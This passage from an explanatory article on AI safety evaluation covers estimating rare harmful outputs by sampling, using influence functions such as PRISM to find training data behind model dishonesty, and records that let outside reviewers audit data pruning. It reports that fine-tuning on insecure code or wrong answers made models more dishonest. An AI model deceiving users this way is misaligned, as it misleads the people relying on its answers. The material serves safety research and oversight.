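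They also describe a more worrying way the estimate can fail. Suppose half of a model's harmful answers are blunt instructions and half are instructions disguised as a story, and the unsafe version almost never writes stories. A sample of 1,000 answers may contain none of the disguised kind. The estimate will then be about half the true value, but it will look stable because the sample contains no sign of the missing answers. Sampling this way is most likely to miss unusual kinds of harmful answers.

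In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) retested Angell and colleagues' method on three categories of harm, using 1,024 samples from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They also tested a method that doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. It generates many answers in parallel, stops at intervals to group the unfinished ones, and generates more continuations for groups that ordinary sampling would rarely explore. It then weights each answer to correct for the extra sampling. The table compares the average estimates from five runs with reference values from 10,000 ordinary samples.

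| Category | Reference | Angell and colleagues' method | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

Angell and colleagues' method was off by 31% to 129%, with the largest error in the rarest category. Errors this large matter little when a developer is looking for a hundredfold increase, but they could hide a doubling.

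The new method also remains more accurate when the definition of harm changes. In a test with a small story-writing model, Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of a toxic story after generating the samples. The error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58% because its samples were concentrated on the original kind of story. The error of the best versions of the new method stayed within about 2%. Without the new method, a developer who revises the harm categories would have to generate new samples each time.

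### Predicting the effect without retraining

Training four models several times is expensive, so it would be useful to predict the effect of removing an example. Influence functions do this by estimating how a small change in the weight of one training example would alter the trained model. The usual score for a training example z is

g_zᵀ H⁻¹ g_target,

where g_z is the gradient of the loss on that example, g_target is the gradient for the behavior of interest, and H describes how steeply the training loss curves in each direction. A large score, positive or negative, means that the example has a strong effect on the behavior.

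Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, changed how g_target combines several examples of the behavior. Each example q has a response y⁺ that shows the behavior and a response y⁻ that does not. Its weight is

π_q = P(y⁺) / [P(y⁺) + P(y⁻)],

where P is the model's probability for a response, adjusted for length. The examples that the model already leans toward therefore count the most.

The researchers tested PRISM by using it to repair harmful training data. They fine-tuned three models with 8 or 14 billion parameters on mixtures in which 1% to 50% of the examples contained insecure code, wrong math or wrong medical answers. Such training can make a model more dishonest in general. They then ranked the training examples by influence on that dishonesty, removed the highest-ranked ones and trained again. These are averages over the 20 mixtures, calculated from the paper's figures:

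| Data removed | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2% |
| Random examples | 56.9% |
| Chosen by IF-Guide, an earlier influence method | 55.2% |
| Chosen by PRISM | 53.1% |

PRISM did better than random removal on 19 of the 20 mixtures and tied on the other. That consistency is more convincing than any single result, because each figure comes from only one training run. The test apparently had 274 questions, which gives each figure a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The examples of dishonesty that guided the ranking came from the same benchmark, so the method might do less well on failures that nobody has observed yet.

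PRISM's weighting is a particular problem for rare refusals. If a model gives the correct response a weight of 0.9 on a common request but only 0.1 on the bank card request, the common request counts nine times as much. The training examples that would correct the rare mistake may then get low scores. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss parts of a behavior if the target examples are incomplete, and can exclude useful minority patterns if they are poorly chosen.

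*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) mentions that influence scores can also miss the effect of removing a whole group. Suppose a dataset has three similar fever-syrup examples, and any one of them is enough to teach the warning. Removing just one changes nothing, so each gets a score near zero. Adding up the scores predicts that removing all three would also be harmless, when in fact the model would lose the warning.

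The mathematics behind influence scores assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks, and the effect of removing one example can be smaller than the random variation between runs. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore tested the scores on behaviors that disappeared when they retrained a model without the relevant sentences. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern. For facts, at most 35% contained both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and most of the others mentioned only one. Simple keyword matching did better on another grammatical pattern, which appeared in all ten of its top-ranked sentences, compared with at most 30% for the influence methods.

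A test by Rosser and Lee was even less favorable. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and 18.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful. Removing a random half of the data lowered this to 13.9%, and removing the half with the highest influence scores lowered it to 12.2%. Removing the half that a language model judged worst after reading the examples lowered it to zero.

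Influence scores are best used to help choose which pruned examples to read or restore first. A low score is not good evidence that removing a rare example is safe.

### Records for an outside reviewer

An outsider can check a pruning decision only if the developer keeps enough information to repeat it:

- every example in the original dataset, with its category labels, its score and whether it survived
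- the scoring model, formula, code, random seeds, threshold and exemptions
- the instructions for labeling categories and the results of any human checks
- every example that the developer restored, rewrote or relabeled, with the reason
- the number of prompts and failures for each category and training run, with the model's answers and the version of the judge
- the largest loss in any category that the developer would accept, written down before testing

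The record should include runs that failed or gave unwelcome results, because a developer who trains ten models and reports only the best three can make almost any pruning rule look safe. It should also describe the finished dataset, which may not match the intended settings, as happened with Kazemi Rad and colleagues' guard model.

With these records, a reviewer could recount the categories, rescore a few hundred examples and have a different judge assess a sample of the answers. Lin and colleagues similarly recommend documenting the target behavior, having people review selected or removed data, and testing the model's safety before deployment.

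Some removed prompts may be too dangerous or private to publish. The developer can let a reviewer read them in a secure setting and publish only the counts. Publishing a cryptographic hash of each data file before training would let the reviewer confirm that the file hasn't changed since.
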